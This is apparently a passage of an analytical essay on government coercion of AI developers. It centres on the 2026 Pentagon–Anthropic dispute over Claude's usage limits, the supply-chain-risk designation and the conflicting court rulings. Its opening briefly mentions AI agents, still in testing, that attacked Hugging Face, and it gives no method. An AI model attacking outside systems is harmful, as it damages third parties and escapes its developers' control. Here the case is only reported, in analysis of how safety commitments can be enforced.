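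Testing before release would also miss some of the danger. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still undergoing tests, and most of them ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. A developer could keep its most dangerous model for its own research and never sell it. To cover such models, the coalition would have to make market access depend on how a company trains and tests every model it builds, including those it does not sell. The auditors would then need access to laboratories in the United States or China.

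### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the American government used coercion against the AI developer Anthropic when it could have ended their contract. The Pentagon wanted to remove contract terms that limited the use of Anthropic's model, Claude, and Anthropic was trying to keep them; it had not broken a safety promise.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. Amodei repeatedly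 offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive government systems, or might invoke a law that could compel it to provide its services. The ultimatum had a deadline and a clear demand, both of which Schelling thought compellence needs. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

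Hegseth told Anthropic at the meeting that the Pentagon had many other vendors, so it did have alternatives. Suppose that Claude without restrictions was worth 10 to the Pentagon and another vendor was worth 8, and that trying to coerce Anthropic took 1 off the result either way. If the other vendor was still available after a failed attempt, the Pentagon needed at least a 50 per cent chance of success for coercion to be worth trying. If failure also brought lawsuits and lost goodwill that reduced the 8 to 7, it needed at least 67 per cent. On these invented numbers, the Pentagon was in much the same position as the buyer with a late supplier.

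The Pentagon may have had reasons that this calculation leaves out. Other developers were watching, and making an example of Anthropic might have discouraged them from asking for similar limits. Ending its own contract would also have left Claude in the software that contractors supplied, so to leave completely, the Pentagon had to stop contractors from using Claude in their work for it. But that does not explain Hegseth's ban on all other business with Anthropic, which would have covered a defence contractor that used Claude only for civilian customers.

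The wider ban made the penalty far larger than a lost contract. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to another model for its work with a federal agency. Anthropic still refused to remove the limits, telling the court that doing so would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created the company. Its gain from persisting, g, was therefore probably very large.

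It is disputed whether agreeing would have protected Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats a later government filing as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the penalty by accepting the terms on 27 February, because the government said its distrust did not depend on the contract. If Anthropic had expected that at the time, no threat could have persuaded it. But the ultimatum implied that agreeing would help, as did an email on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, in which the Pentagon's negotiator told Amodei that the two sides were "very close here". Hegseth had meanwhile called his decision final. A target that receives such conflicting messages cannot easily tell what compliance would bring.

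The government's supporters say the armed forces cannot depend on a supplier that might limit a lawful operation. Thayer (2026) argues this in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to one that supplies a critical system while keeping control over how the military lawfully uses it. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) paraphrases Anthropic's lawyer as answering that the government could "just not buy it" if the model did not meet its needs.

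The government had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and two federal courts reached different results.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the law covers | An "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" one |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
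| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic could not access Claude once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon tested each version before use. She held that the government had retaliated against protected speech and denied Anthropic a chance to respond. She also held that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, which she called a secondary boycott. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and to end its contracts lawfully.

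The appeals court considered only the designation under the second law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority saw the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude as manipulation of the product, whatever Anthropic's motive. The judges cited cases where Claude had refused tasks for government users, and accepted that the Pentagon could make a "clean break" instead of reviewing each system. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that a contractor would now have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

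The two courts agree more than their results suggest. The majority in Washington did not dispute Judge Lin's conclusion that Anthropic had not acted with the hostile motive required by the first law. It upheld something close to exit, the removal of Claude from the Pentagon's own systems and from contractors' work for it. Judge Lin struck down the measures that went further. The courts disagree about why the government acted, which matters to other developers. If it acted because Anthropic refused its terms, another company can avoid the penalty by accepting them, but if it acted because of public criticism, that company may also have to keep quiet.

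The case is therefore weak evidence about whether governments can make developers keep safety promises. It shows that a government can threaten a developer with losses many times larger than the value of a contract, and that a company with plenty of other customers may still refuse. A developer that had dropped a safeguard to save money might give in much sooner, because it would have less at stake than Anthropic believed it had. Governments can also use the same powers against safety, as the Pentagon did when it demanded fewer restrictions.

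On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).
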